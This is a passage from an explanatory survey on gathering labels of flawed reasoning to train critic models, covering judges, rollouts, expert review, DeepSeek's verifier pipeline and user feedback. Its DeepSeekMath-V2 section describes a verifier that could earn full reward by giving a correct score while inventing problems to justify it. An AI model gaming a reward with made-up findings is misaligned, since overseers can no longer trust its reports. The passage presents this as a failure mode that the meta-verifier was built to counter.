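A developer can also ask a strong model, called a judge, to read the solution and identify the first wrong step. The judge has an advantage over the critic it helps to train because the developer can show it the reference answer.

Yang and colleagues, who studied errors in reading tables, give an example of how much a reference answer can help a judge find a flaw. A question asked which country had won the most silver medals. The generator answered "Soviet Union" because it took that country's 7, which had asterisks around it, from the gold column. The correct answer was Sweden, which had won 4 silver medals to the Soviet Union's 3. Without the reference answer, the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, treated the generator's reading as a reasonable guess about an oddly formatted number and found no error. It checked the columns and found the mistake when it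 was given the reference answer.

When no reference answer is available, the judge can solve the problem before reading the solution, so that the solution can't mislead it. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a test of linear algebra, used this method for every type of problem except eigenvalues. For those, the judge received an answer certified by algebra software and only had to find where the solution first went wrong.

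A reference answer can also mislead a judge. The judge may accept flawed reasoning if the generator's answer matches the reference, and if it doesn't, the judge may report whichever kind of error it was told to look for. Yang and colleagues told their judge that a wrong answer does not always mean a table-reading error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which concerns physics problems, warns its judge that a correct answer can follow a false step. In another of its set-ups, the judge sees one step at a time, without the later steps or the reference answer.

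Judges' accuracy varies widely with the task. Three annotators checked 100 of the judgments in Yang and colleagues' study and agreed with 92.67% of them on average, but the judge only had to say whether a passage contained a table-reading error. Identifying the exact step where reasoning goes wrong is harder. *Cliff* (2026) compared several judges with human experts on wrong maths solutions, and the judge that was best at solving the problems agreed strongly with the experts about the first wrong step.

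*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports much weaker results on 311 records of AI agents at work, each with 30 steps and one planted error. GPT-4.1 identified the step containing the error in 58.8% of the records and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. Most of their wrong answers named a later step (87 of 128 for GPT-4.1 and 105 of 133 for Claude Sonnet 5). Such labels would teach a critic to report a consequence of the mistake instead of the mistake. The judges were also unstable. A third model, o3, changed its answer on 88 records when given a different version of the input, although its accuracy rose by only 4.5 percentage points. Natural errors in maths solutions may be easier to locate than planted ones in agent records, but these results give developers a reason to check a judge on their own material before trusting its labels.

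### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

The best-known comparison comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained small process reward models, which are critics that give a verdict on each step of a solution. One learned from rollout labels on 860,000 solutions, with eight rollouts per step. Another learned from a judge's labels on the same solutions, and a third from human labels on 264,000 solutions in PRM800K, a public dataset.

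The team then tested whether each critic could find the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions, or recognise that there was none. The scores below combine accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, and a critic must do well on both to score highly. The problems get harder from left to right, from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
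|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The critic trained on rollouts was the best of the three on school arithmetic and by far the worst on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, it found the first wrong step in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and reported an error in almost half of the correct ones. One would expect this if many of its training labels came from hard problems where all eight rollouts from a correct step had failed.

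The comparison between rollouts and the judge is fair because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels came from a different, smaller set limited to MATH problems, so their lead may partly reflect the choice of solutions. Still, the critic trained on the human labels did best on olympiad problems unlike any in its training data.

The order reversed in a different test, in which the team generated eight answers to each problem and had each critic choose one. Accuracy averaged 65.9% with the critic trained on rollout labels, 65.3% with the one trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% with the one trained on human labels. None beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The differences are small, but Luo and colleagues also found that their rollout labels outperformed PRM800K at helping to select answers. Rollouts estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so it makes sense that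 they train a critic better for picking answers likely to be correct than for finding mistakes. The first test is more relevant to a developer who wants the critic to explain errors.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition, and a critic trained on them matched the one trained on all of the judge's labels. Trained on a larger collection filtered the same way, their 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge, a much larger model, scored 61.2 on the same task.

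Keeping only the solutions on which rollouts and the judge agree probably helps because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Rollouts from a sound step can fail because the problem is hard, but difficulty alone gives a judge no reason to object to the step. This filter is likely to introduce selection bias, since the methods will disagree on solutions whose first error is hard to locate.

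A developer can train on the share of successful rollouts or reduce it to a verdict of sound or wrong. Luo and colleagues found that the share worked better, with 70.1% accuracy against 63.3%. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference on unfiltered data, but verdicts were clearly better after filtering. They suggest that noise in the labels had hidden the difference.

Work from 2026 mostly tries to make better use of noisy labels. The method in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses the critic's own confident predictions to correct labels during training. This raised the critic's average score for judging steps by up to 27 percentage points over critics trained on the uncorrected labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that a step labelled sound is less likely to be so when only one or two of its rollouts succeeded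 than when most did. A developer who has saved the rollout counts can therefore pick out the more reliable solutions without running more rollouts.

Gan and colleagues train a critic on a small number of human step labels and many solutions for which they know only whether the outcome was right. For each step, the critic estimates the chance that it breaks sound reasoning and the chance that it repairs broken reasoning. Suppose the reasoning so far is 90% likely to be sound, and the next step has a 30% chance of breaking sound reasoning and a 50% chance of repairing broken reasoning. The reasoning is then sound after that step with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 68%. Because each estimate depends on the previous one, the outcome of the whole solution provides some information about every step. When the critic guided a search for solutions, results were 5.6% better on average than with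 the Qwen team's released critic.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

These methods for finding the first wrong step are usually applied to solutions with wrong answers, so they miss many flawed solutions whose final answers are correct.

Yang and colleagues checked model responses for table-reading errors. On WTQ, a set of general questions about tables, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B gave the right answer 77.14% of the time. A judge found a table-reading error in 14.04% of its responses, and 46.89% of the responses with such an error still had the right answer.

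In 1,000 responses, then, about 140 contain a table-reading error. A developer who keeps only wrong answers collects about 229 responses, of which about 75 contain a table-reading error and 154 are wrong for some other reason, such as a miscalculation. The filter misses the remaining 66 or so responses with a table-reading error, which are mixed in with more than 700 sound ones. If the developer then labels all the right answers as sound reasoning, between 8% and 9% of those labels are wrong because of table-reading errors alone.

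The share that a wrong-answer filter catches depends heavily on the task. These are the figures for Qwen3-8B on four sets of table problems, worked out per 1,000 responses and rounded:

| Problems | Contain a table-reading error | Caught by a wrong answer | Missed because the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ, general questions | 140 | 75 | 66 |
| TableBench, fact checking and numerical questions | 106 | 91 | 14 |
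| FinQA, financial questions | 336 | 145 | 191 |
| SciTab, true-or-false claims | 141 | 48 | 92 |

Some of the missed errors don't change the answer. In one SciTab response, the model misquoted a score of 0.714 as 0.704 while checking that another method had scored higher. The other method scored 0.763, so the conclusion held either way. A critic should probably still report the misquotation, since a reader might reuse the number, but it matters less than an error that changes the answer.

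The judge's mistakes add uncertainty. Most responses contain no table-reading error, so even a low rate of false alarms would inflate the error count. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of the sound WTQ responses, about 26 of the 140 errors would be false alarms. Most of those 26 responses would probably have correct final answers, which would make the filter look worse than it is.

In ProcessBench, human experts checked solutions to mathematics problems. Among those with right answers, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, then, a right answer came with sound reasoning only about half the time. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, so some of these solutions had gaps rather than false statements. Twelve open models from 2024 or earlier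 generated the solutions, and current models may well do better.

Solutions with right answers can still contain flaws, however. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models look for defects in solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The generator, nemotron-3-super, answered 80% correctly. The panel reported an average of 0.99 defects per solution with a right answer and 4.86 per solution with a wrong one. For defects it considered fatal, the averages were 0.17 and 2.31. Because right answers were four times as common, they contained about 45% of all reported defects and 23% of the fatal ones. A developer who collected only wrong answers would miss all of these defects.

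Rollouts are little help in finding wrong steps in a solution that reaches the right answer. The solution is itself a successful completion from each of its steps, including the wrong ones. New rollouts from those steps will often succeed too, so the wrong steps will look correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested critics on the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. A critic trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the wrong step in only 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. The 7-billion-parameter critic trained on solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed reached 53.9%. To collect this kind of flaw, a developer needs a judge or an expert to read solutions with right answers, which gives up much of the effort saved by checking only answers.

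### When the answer check is wrong

A solution can also fail the answer check without containing a mistake. The simplest cause is faulty matching, as when a program that compares text character by character rejects "1/2" because the reference answer is "0.5". Yang and colleagues used text matching for most of their table problems. Zheng and colleagues had a language model compare the answers, which handles differences in notation better but can also make mistakes.

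The reference answer may also be wrong. In mathematics, the two problems together seem to have a small effect. Zheng and colleagues report that in under 1% of cases the answer disagreed with the reference but the experts found no error in the solution. Most of these were olympiad problems. The true rate could be higher, because the experts had seen the reference answers and may have searched harder for a mistake when the answers differed. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of all solutions because the experts could not agree on them.

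Reference answers can be much worse in other fields. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two datasets for translating English sentences into logical formulas. A program marks a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula. The reference was wrong in 42.5% of 275 FOLIO examples and 42% of 100 MALLS examples. Some of the wrong formulas had mismatched brackets, but most were well-formed and misrepresented the sentence, for instance by leaving out information. 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences had more than one defensible translation, but only one counted as correct.

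Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models tested, appeared to fail on 49.1% of the examples with the original FOLIO references and 25.8% with corrected ones. Its apparent failures fell by nearly half, although part of the gain may come from corrections to the list of symbols that the model had to use. The two weaker models gained less, so wrong references, like faulty unit tests, seem to distort results more for better generators.

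Checking every reference by hand takes a lot of work, but a model can decide which ones to check first. Gemma marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong, so the formulas it rejected were worth checking. People who reviewed only the formulas a model had flagged could bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy after checking about 20% of the examples. Without the flags, they would have had to check more than 76%.

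Answers that are easy to guess cause the opposite problem, because a solution with flawed reasoning can pass the check. If a model's reasoning on a true-or-false question is no better than chance, half of its flawed solutions will end in the right answer. This probably contributes to the high share of missed errors on SciTab. It can't fully explain that share, because the filter also missed more than half of the errors on FinQA, where the answers are mostly numbers, which are harder to guess.

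Guessing is an even bigger problem for rollouts. Suppose a step in a true-or-false problem is wrong, and every completion from there is no better than a guess. All eight rollouts will fail only once in 256 attempts, so the wrong step will almost always pass as sound. With four answer options, all eight will fail about 10% of the time, still far too rarely to locate the error. For such problems, a developer can rewrite the question to require an open answer, or have a judge or an expert look for the wrong step.

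## What does expert review of sampled outputs find?

Legal arguments, short stories and most medical advice have no unit test or answer key. To collect natural flaws in such outputs, a developer has to pay people who know the subject to read them. This yields reference flaws directly, but it is slow, and reviewers miss many flaws and often disagree about the ones they report.

### From a sampled response to a described flaw

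A developer running a review samples outputs, briefs the reviewers, has them mark where each flaw is and what kind it is, asks a second reviewer to check the marks, and settles any disputes. One example is *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in model responses. Its researchers had three models write stories, ideas and advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, then recruited 44 native speakers who had each spent at least half their life in the country concerned.

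Two native speakers read each response independently. For each error they noticed, they highlighted the words, marked the error as cultural or linguistic, rated its severity and explained it. For example, one story presents the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many Indonesians associate a sudden smell of jasmine with spirits and death. In a second round, each checked the errors the other had marked.

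A model sorted the errors by type later, using the written explanations, so the native speakers did not have to choose from a detailed list. On a sample of 191 errors, the model agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.56 for the model and 0.59 for people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A developer can therefore ask reviewers for explanations and leave the sorting until later.

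Reviewers' verdicts can depend on what they know about the sample. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) saw this while building *FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets of correct and flawed solutions. For one dataset, ten clinicians reviewed GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, in a sample designed so that 80% of the answers were wrong. The clinicians were told this only after the first 149 questions. The one clinician who reviewed every answer then agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6% of questions, down from 69.1%) and with the official answers more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other nine, who shared the second readings, showed no clear change. Such a warning may help a reviewer who trusts the model too much, but it could cause false alarms if most outputs are sound.

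When reviewers disagree, a developer can drop the flaw, ask another expert or record the disagreement. *JuICE* keeps an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. This limits false alarms but loses any real error that only one reviewer could recognise. For *FindTheFlaws*, a computer science lecturer settled 32 disputed programming problems. Some disputes have no right answer. In a dataset on Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar, one reviewer objected that both answer options broke a grammatical rule in 18 of the 48 questions. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that rule matters. The researchers flagged these questions so that others could leave them out.

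Having a second person check everything is expensive, so some developers check only a sample. When OpenAI's contractors compared critiques for CriticGPT, a more experienced reviewer checked a random selection of their work. The median share checked per contractor was 14%.

### Which outputs to read

Suppose a generator has answered 9,000 easy questions, with flaws in 2% of the answers, and 1,000 hard ones, with flaws in 30%. In total, 480 of the 10,000 answers (4.8%) are flawed. The developer can afford expert review of 200 answers.

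| Sampling design | Easy answers read | Hard answers read | Flawed answers found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (every answer is equally likely) | 180 | 20 | 10 |
| Stratified (100 from each group) | 100 | 100 | 32 |
| Targeted (hard answers only) | 0 | 200 | 60 |

These figures assume that reviewers find every flaw. The uniform sample is representative of the generator's output, but it yields only about ten flawed answers, too few to train a critic on. Its estimate of prevalence could also easily be off by two or three percentage points.

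The stratified sample contains three times as many flawed answers. The developer can still estimate overall prevalence by weighting each group's flaw rate by its share of all answers: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. *JuICE* uses a stratified design, with 150 responses for each of seven combinations of country and language.

The targeted sample finds more flawed answers than any other sample, but it misses all 180 flawed answers to easy questions, which are more than a third of the total. It also gives no estimate of how common flaws are overall.

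OpenAI targeted its labelling for PRM800K, the public dataset whose human labels trained one of the Qwen team's critics. It favoured solutions that its current critic rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. Such a solution almost certainly contains a mistake that the critic has overlooked, so labelling it is more useful than labelling one whose mistakes the critic already catches. But like other filters for wrong answers, this one misses flawed solutions with right answers.

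A developer can combine the designs by spending most of the budget on targeted outputs and the rest on a small uniform sample. The uniform sample shows roughly how often flaws occur and whether the targeted sample misses any common kind of flaw.

### What the reviewers found

The table below includes ReaLMistake, a dataset that Kamoi and colleagues built from tasks that were hard for GPT-4. Adversarial MedQA and CELS are the two *FindTheFlaws* datasets with mostly natural errors.

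| Collection | Reviewers | Outputs reviewed | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaLMistake | 14 faculty members and graduate students | 900 responses | About 650 flawed responses |
| Adversarial MedQA | 10 clinicians | 319 medical answers | 255 wrong answers, according to the official key |
| CELS | 10 specialists in law, medicine or Lojban | 452 arguments | 1,896 flawed sentences |
| *JuICE* | 44 native speakers | 1,050 responses | 7,470 marked errors |

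The figures in the last column can't be compared fairly because the collections count different things. The *JuICE* total also includes errors that two models detected and people then confirmed.

Kamoi and colleagues' annotators spent 90 hours on the 900 responses. If that is their combined time, it comes to six minutes per response. They could work this quickly because the tasks required only high-school mathematics and knowledge found in Wikipedia, and the inputs were a few hundred words long. Kamoi and colleagues left out criteria that people judge differently, such as whether a summary includes the most important points. This makes the labels more reliable, but a critic trained on them would see no examples of flaws that fall under those criteria.

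The flaws reviewers find also depend largely on the task. GPT-4 broke an explicit instruction in 57.1% of its responses when writing a maths problem that had to meet several requirements, but in 5.7% when checking a claim against evidence.

The clinicians who reviewed Adversarial MedQA took much longer, a median of 29 minutes per question, including the time to work out their own answer. If the mean was similar, reviewing all 319 answers twice took about 300 hours. GPT-4's errors are natural because it was meant to answer correctly, although Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that most answers would be wrong.

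CELS is a less clear case of naturally occurring flaws. Recchia and colleagues took 113 questions with two possible answers and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each argue for both, so half of the arguments defend the wrong answer. Nobody told the models to insert errors, but it is hard to defend a wrong answer without making any.

The other three *FindTheFlaws* datasets contain planted errors, so a developer who wants natural flaws should keep them separate. For Modified TheoremQA, GPT-4 added errors to 95 correct solutions, and the researchers corrected its edits by hand. For GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions to science questions, and experts, most of them with PhDs, revised 165 of the 198 drafts to make the errors subtler. Python650 includes 325 programs with a bug that GPT-4 inserted and later failed to detect.

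Python650 also contains GPT-4's explanations of why each program does or doesn't work. Programmers reported problems in 323 of the 648 explanations that gave the right verdict. This is about half, similar to the share for ProcessBench's hardest maths problems.

The *JuICE* researchers call an error thin if it is a simple language mistake or a false statement that someone could look up, and thick if recognising it takes a sense of context or connotation, as with the jasmine. Thick errors made up 69.7% of the errors people found in American English responses but only 36.1% in Bengali ones, where most were simple language mistakes. The researchers say this may be because the language mistakes drew readers' attention away from subtler errors.

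They had tried to prevent this by running a grammar-correcting model over every response before the review. This helps reviewers focus on less obvious flaws, but it also means *JuICE* cannot show how often the original responses contained grammatical errors.

### How often reviewers find the same flaws

In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries. One group marked 176 errors and the other 154, but few of them matched. With one group's marks as the reference, the other's had an F1 score of 0.20 under strict passage matching and 0.34 under looser matching. The groups disagreed partly about where errors began and ended, but they also seem to have noticed different errors.

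In CELS, reviewers judged whole sentences, so they did not have to decide where an error begins. In the table below, a flaw counts as confirmed if both reviewers reported it or, in the two legal fields, if at least two of the three did.

| Field | Sentences | Reported by at least one reviewer | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 149 | 104 (70%) |
| Evidence law | 254 | 150 | 92 (61%) |
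| Lojban | 1,938 | 1,410 | 1,102 (78%) |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 1,077 | 598 (56%) |

The two surgery reviewers gave the same verdict on 80% of all sentences, but in most of those sentences neither saw a problem. The 56% figure is therefore more useful to a developer who is collecting flaws.

Reviewers agree more when they check a flaw that someone else has already marked. In *JuICE*, reviewers accepted between 64% and 87% of the errors that the other native speaker had reported, depending on the country and language. Recognising an error is easier than finding it, but a written explanation may also persuade a reviewer to accept a weak claim. Checking removes some false alarms but doesn't reveal errors that both reviewers missed.

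Independent reviews give a rough estimate of how many flaws the reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found. If that reviewer also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20. Together the two found 16, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious flaws, which inflates their estimated coverage. The estimate also assumes that the reported flaws are real and that neither reviewer saw the other's marks before reading.

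A single review can be very unreliable. Recchia and colleagues tested one clinician on the 222 medical questions for which at least one of the two original reviewers had chosen the official answer. The clinician recognised only 44% of the flawed answers, so a dataset built from that review alone would have labelled more than half of them as sound. The clinician's description matched the reference flaw for 34.4% of the flawed answers. In a later version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o3 model matched the reference for 80.4%. However, these questions were unusually hard, and an answer may contain a real error other than the one in the reference.

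Giving reviewers more time per output does not necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI's contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique and could run the code and consult manuals, but they still missed many inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments than the models did, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Reviewing AI agents' work is likely to take even longer, because the record of one task can be far longer than the short programs and answers in these studies.

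### How DeepSeek replaced its expert reviewers

Expert review can also provide the first labels for a process that a developer later automates. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs. The company collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs for them. The proofs tended to be short and full of errors, so the model revised them several times. Experts then scored a random sample of proofs from different areas of mathematics, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error.

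DeepSeek used these scores to train a critic, which the paper calls a verifier. The verifier listed a proof's problems and gave it a score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward for the score was:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

With this reward alone, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score, invent problems to justify it, and still receive the full reward. To prevent this, DeepSeek had experts read the verifier's reports and judge whether the problems were real and justified the score. It trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on their judgments and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of the report, so a correct score with invented problems received little reward.

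The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those ratings, and DeepSeek had trained the verifier to get high ratings from it, so the increase may overstate the improvement.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. DeepSeek began to give the experts several verifier reports on each proof, so that they could check possible problems instead of starting from nothing. It then automated the checking too:

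1. The verifier reads each proof several times and writes a separate report each time.
2. The meta-verifier checks every report of a problem several times, and the report counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid reports give the lowest score that any report gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no report of a problem proves valid, the proof receives a 1.
5. In all other cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

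Suppose the verifier reads a proof eight times. Six of its reports list no errors, and two describe a fatal error and score the proof 0. If DeepSeek requires two valid reports and the meta-verifier confirms both, DeepSeek labels the proof 0. If the meta-verifier confirms only one, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. Experts also judged that the final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That suggests the labels were good enough for training, but not that they caught every error.

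### A second look at flawless answers

Reviewers can use a critic to find flaws that an earlier review missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large number of answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. CriticGPT had been trained to review code, but most of these tasks did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers similarly low.

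At these rates, a developer would need about four reviews to find each seriously flawed answer with the critic's help, and about 17 without it. The critiques' help in finding flaws may explain only part of this difference. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first test, so they may have contained more flaws, and some reviewers may have accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique. A developer could separate these effects by having other people review the same answers without the critiques.

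In the remaining 76% of cases, reviewers did not confirm a substantial problem, so they spent most of their time on false alarms or minor issues. McAleese and colleagues could reduce this waste by starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest, which were more likely to point to a real problem and less likely to contain an invented one.

### How a model's help changes the collection

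Reviewers who start from a model's findings may search less for other flaws. When OpenAI gave contractors a critique that CriticGPT had already written, the contractors often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques by contractors working alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly helped by removing false or trivial comments. A collection made this way will contain many flaws that people working alone would have missed, but few that the model missed.

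*JuICE* allows a more direct comparison because two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked errors separately from the native speakers. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of Gemini's and 24.0% of GPT's. In six of the seven combinations of country and language, both models reported more errors per response than people did, and people accepted most of the models' errors. The models therefore made the final collection much larger, but thick errors make up only 40.5% of it.

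The researchers also tested ten models on the errors that native speakers had reported. None found more than 48% of them, so using any one of these models instead of the native speakers would have left more than half of those errors undetected.

DeepSeek's procedure has a similar weakness. If the verifier detects a certain error in 30% of its readings, the chance that it detects the error at least once in eight independent readings is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so repeated reading works well. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, more readings won't help, and the procedure will label a proof complete and rigorous if its only flaw is of that kind. Training on this label then teaches the verifier to rate such proofs as sound. The generator may make such errors often, because DeepSeek starts each round of generator training from a copy of the verifier, and the two probably have many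 of the same gaps in their knowledge.

Developers can limit this effect by having people read at least some outputs before they see any model's findings, and by recording who found each flaw. When an answer key exists, they can also use the critic's mistakes to choose what people read, as OpenAI did for PRM800K.

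## What can be recovered from user feedback and bug reports?

People who use a model's outputs in their own work sometimes find flaws that tests and hired reviewers miss. They may react by giving a thumbs-down, complaining, deleting a line of code or filing a bug report. Developers can collect these reactions cheaply, and the reactions come from tasks that people actually use the model for. However, most users say nothing when an output is flawed, and some complain about sound outputs. Someone also has to work out which output each reaction refers to.

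### From a reaction to an output

| Signal | How a developer traces it to an output |
|---|---|
| Rating | The user rates a particular answer, so the link is immediate |
| Complaint in the next message | Assume it refers to the answer just before it |
| Edit | Compare the answer with the version the user kept |
| Rejected code | Find the session in which the model wrote it |
| Reverted change | Look up the original change in the project's history |
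| Review comment | Look up the line of code the reviewer commented on |
| Bug report and later fix | Find the lines that the fix replaced, then the change that introduced them |

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to let an online shop export its orders as a spreadsheet. The agent writes 50 lines of code and reports that it has finished. The user tries the export and replies that the totals ignore refunds, so the agent replaces 10 of the 50 lines. The user then asks for a column with each customer's country, and the agent adds 5 lines. Before submitting the work as a pull request, the user decides that the shop doesn't need the column and deletes those 5 lines. A colleague then merges the pull request into the shop's software.

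In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect outcomes with an agent's work using records from OpenHands, a coding agent. They split each conversation into segments, which run from a user's request to the point where the agent reports that it has finished. They then matched commits (saved changes to the code) to segments by searching the output of the agent's tools for commit identifiers. They left unclear cases unlabelled.

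For each segment with a matching commit, they calculated how much of its code survived:

code survival = lines still present in the merged version / lines the segment added or changed

The invented conversation has three segments:

| Request | Lines written | Lines that survive | Code survival | Pull request merged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export the orders | 50 | 40 | 80% | Yes |
| Include refunds | 10 | 10 | 100% | Yes |
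| Add the country column | 5 | 0 | 0% | Yes |

If the developer treats a merge as success, all three segments look sound, including the one with the wrong totals. Code survival is more precise, but it gives the worst score to the country column, which worked correctly, and a fairly good score to the code with the bug. Only the user's complaint identifies the bug, and it also describes what was wrong, so it can serve as the reference flaw.

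In real records, several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and users may add their own corrections before merging it. Wang and colleagues also distrust ratings, because users may click by accident, judge by first impressions or discover a bug only later. Only about 6% of the 151,837 segments had a known merge outcome, and about 4% had a code-survival score.

To make use of the other segments, they had OpenAI's o3 model check each one for 24 features. These covered the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests, and the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. They then trained a critic to predict both the features and the outcomes. When the critic chose among eight attempts at a SWE-bench task, it did 15.9 percentage points better than a random choice, counting only tasks where some attempts succeeded and others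 failed.

Critics trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance at predicting outcomes in real use. This suggests that failures in real use differ from failed tests. The benchmark critics may still have been good at finding bugs, because whether code survives also depends on whether the user still wanted it.

### Complaints in chat logs

Unlike code repositories, chats have no commits, so a developer has to find feedback in what users write. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts this feedback into five types. A user may rephrase the request, say the answer is wrong and explain why, say it is wrong without explaining, ask for something missing, or express approval.

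One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback. They held 101 pieces of feedback, 92 of them negative. The user said that the answer was wrong and supplied information about the error in only 18. In 13 others, the user just said it was wrong, and in 37 they repeated or rephrased the request. In most of these cases, a developer would have to work out what was wrong, much as with a failed test.

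Three later projects also looked for feedback in chat logs. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from the two collections. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' reactions in WildChat into levels of satisfaction.

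| Study | How often feedback occurred | How well a model extracted it |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | In about 30% of conversations | Precision 43%, recall 58% |
| Shi and colleagues | In 12.8% of conversations with several turns | Agreement with people (kappa) of 0.69 on satisfaction and 0.50 on dissatisfaction |
| Liu, Zhang and Choi | In more than half of users' later messages | Precision 61%, recall 36% |
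| Peng and colleagues | In 18% of follow-up messages | Little noise in a check of 100 examples |

The rates differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Don-Yehiya and Shi counted conversations, while Liu and Peng counted messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi treated a rephrased request or a question about missing detail as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues classified a message as neutral unless it explicitly expressed an opinion of the answer. The broader definition of negative feedback finds more possible flaws, but it will also pick up users who changed their minds.

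The weak point is extracting feedback from conversations automatically. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, to find feedback in the conversations they had already labelled by hand. It returned 134 pieces of feedback, of which 58 (43%) were correct. Many of the others were debatable. For example, a user asked a model how it worked and, after a general answer, asked whether they could build it on their own computer. Mixtral labelled this as a request for missing information, while the researcher had labelled it as a new question. The same method produced 173,859 examples from the full collection. If its precision stayed at 43%, only about 75,000 were real feedback.

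The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. When asked only to find text that showed how satisfied the user was, without the five types, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the manual labels. It often picked out the user's original request, which can't be feedback because it comes before the answer.

Liu, Zhang and Choi wrote new instructions with examples for GPT-4o-mini. The model recognised 69% of the feedback in short excerpts that always ended in feedback. In whole conversations, where it also had to decide which messages contained feedback, it recognised 36%. Missed complaints do little harm if a developer collects only the answers that users complained about. But if the developer labels all other answers as free of flaws, each missed complaint about a real flaw becomes a wrong label.

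A model's next answer is also an unreliable correction. A reward model given the user's complaint preferred the revised answer to the original 58% of the time in the LMSYS logs and 74% of the time in WildChat. A developer who compares the two answers to locate a flaw may therefore be comparing one flawed answer with another.

### Training on what users said

Most of these researchers used the feedback to train generators, so their results are only indirect evidence about critics. The gains were often large, but the feedback itself contributed little to them.

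Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's in 78% of comparisons, and in 79% when the training data also included answers that users had called wrong. Training on randomly chosen chats instead gave 75%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from training on chat answers of any kind.

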